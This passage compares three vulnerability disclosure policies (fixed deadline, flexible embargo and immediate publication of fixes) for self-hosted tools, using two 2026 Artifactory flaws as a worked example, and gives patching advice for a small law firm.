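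### Three policies for a tool that many organizations run

Artifactory differs from PHP and curl in two ways that affect the choice of disclosure policy. One company's paid staff write all its fixes, so few outside distributors need early notice. Thousands of customers also have to install each fix themselves.

| Policy | Best suited to | Main danger for a self-hosted tool |
|---|---|---|
| Short fixed deadline | A vendor that can fix quickly but may put it off | Publication before there is a fix |
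| Flexible embargo | A flaw that many products share | No end date, and more people who can leak |
| Immediate publication of fixes | Minor flaws in open-source code | Attackers read the fix before customers install it |

A fixed 30-day deadline would have made a modest difference to the two Artifactory flaws that Oligo reported on June 25, 2026. JFrog had already fixed the more serious flaw when the 30 days ended on July 25, so customers would have learned the reason for the update 18 days before JFrog gave it. JFrog fixed the other flaw on July 27. Under Anthropic's rules, the deadline for that flaw would have depended on its disputed severity score. A score of 7.1 counts as high, so the finder could have published two days before the fix, though JFrog might have finished sooner if it had faced that deadline. A score of 5.4 counts as medium, which would have given JFrog until August 9.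 Deadlines that depend on severity therefore give both sides a reason to argue about the score.

**A flexible embargo** is OpenAI's usual approach when it reports flaws in other companies' software. Its timelines are open-ended by default, according to C# Corner's *OpenAI's New Approach to Third-Party Vulnerabilities*. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) also covers flaws the company discovers while using a product, as happened with Artifactory. Flexibility makes sense when a fix requires redesigning part of the product, but without a deadline, customers depend on how urgently the vendor treats the problem. Early notice also tends to go to large organizations that can prepare protections for others, so small organizations, such as a local law firm, would probably hear last.

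**Immediate publication of fixes** removes the period in which a vendor has a fix and customers don't. For an open-source project, it can let attackers see the code before there is a release, as they could with cohttp. A vendor of closed software can avoid this by preparing the fix in private and releasing it for every supported version at once. Attackers will still study the release, so it should come with a clear advisory that explains why customers should install it quickly.

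A 30-day disclosure deadline is probably best for serious flaws in a product like Artifactory, with the fix and advisory published together as soon as both are ready. The finder should extend the deadline only for a stated reason and to a new fixed date. Minor flaws can wait for the next regular release, unless they combine with others into something worse, as several of Artifactory's did.

Advance notice is harder to get right. If JFrog announced on Monday that a critical fix was coming on Tuesday, the law firm could have somebody ready to install it. But attackers would also learn where to look, and Chainguard's team needed only one night. For a critical flaw, a day's notice seems a reasonable compromise, provided it doesn't name the affected part of the product, but a week's notice would be too long.

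Disclosure deadlines make little difference to a customer who takes a month to update. Red Hat's head of product security, Vincent Danen, warns that models find flaws faster than companies can install fixes (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Exposes the Enterprise Patch Gap as Exploitation Hits "Minus Seven Days"*). The law firm can prepare by keeping a test server, practicing the upgrade and deciding in advance who may restart the repository during a training run. If it can't install a critical fix within a day or two, it should be ready to block all connections to the server until it can, even though this will stop its training jobs.
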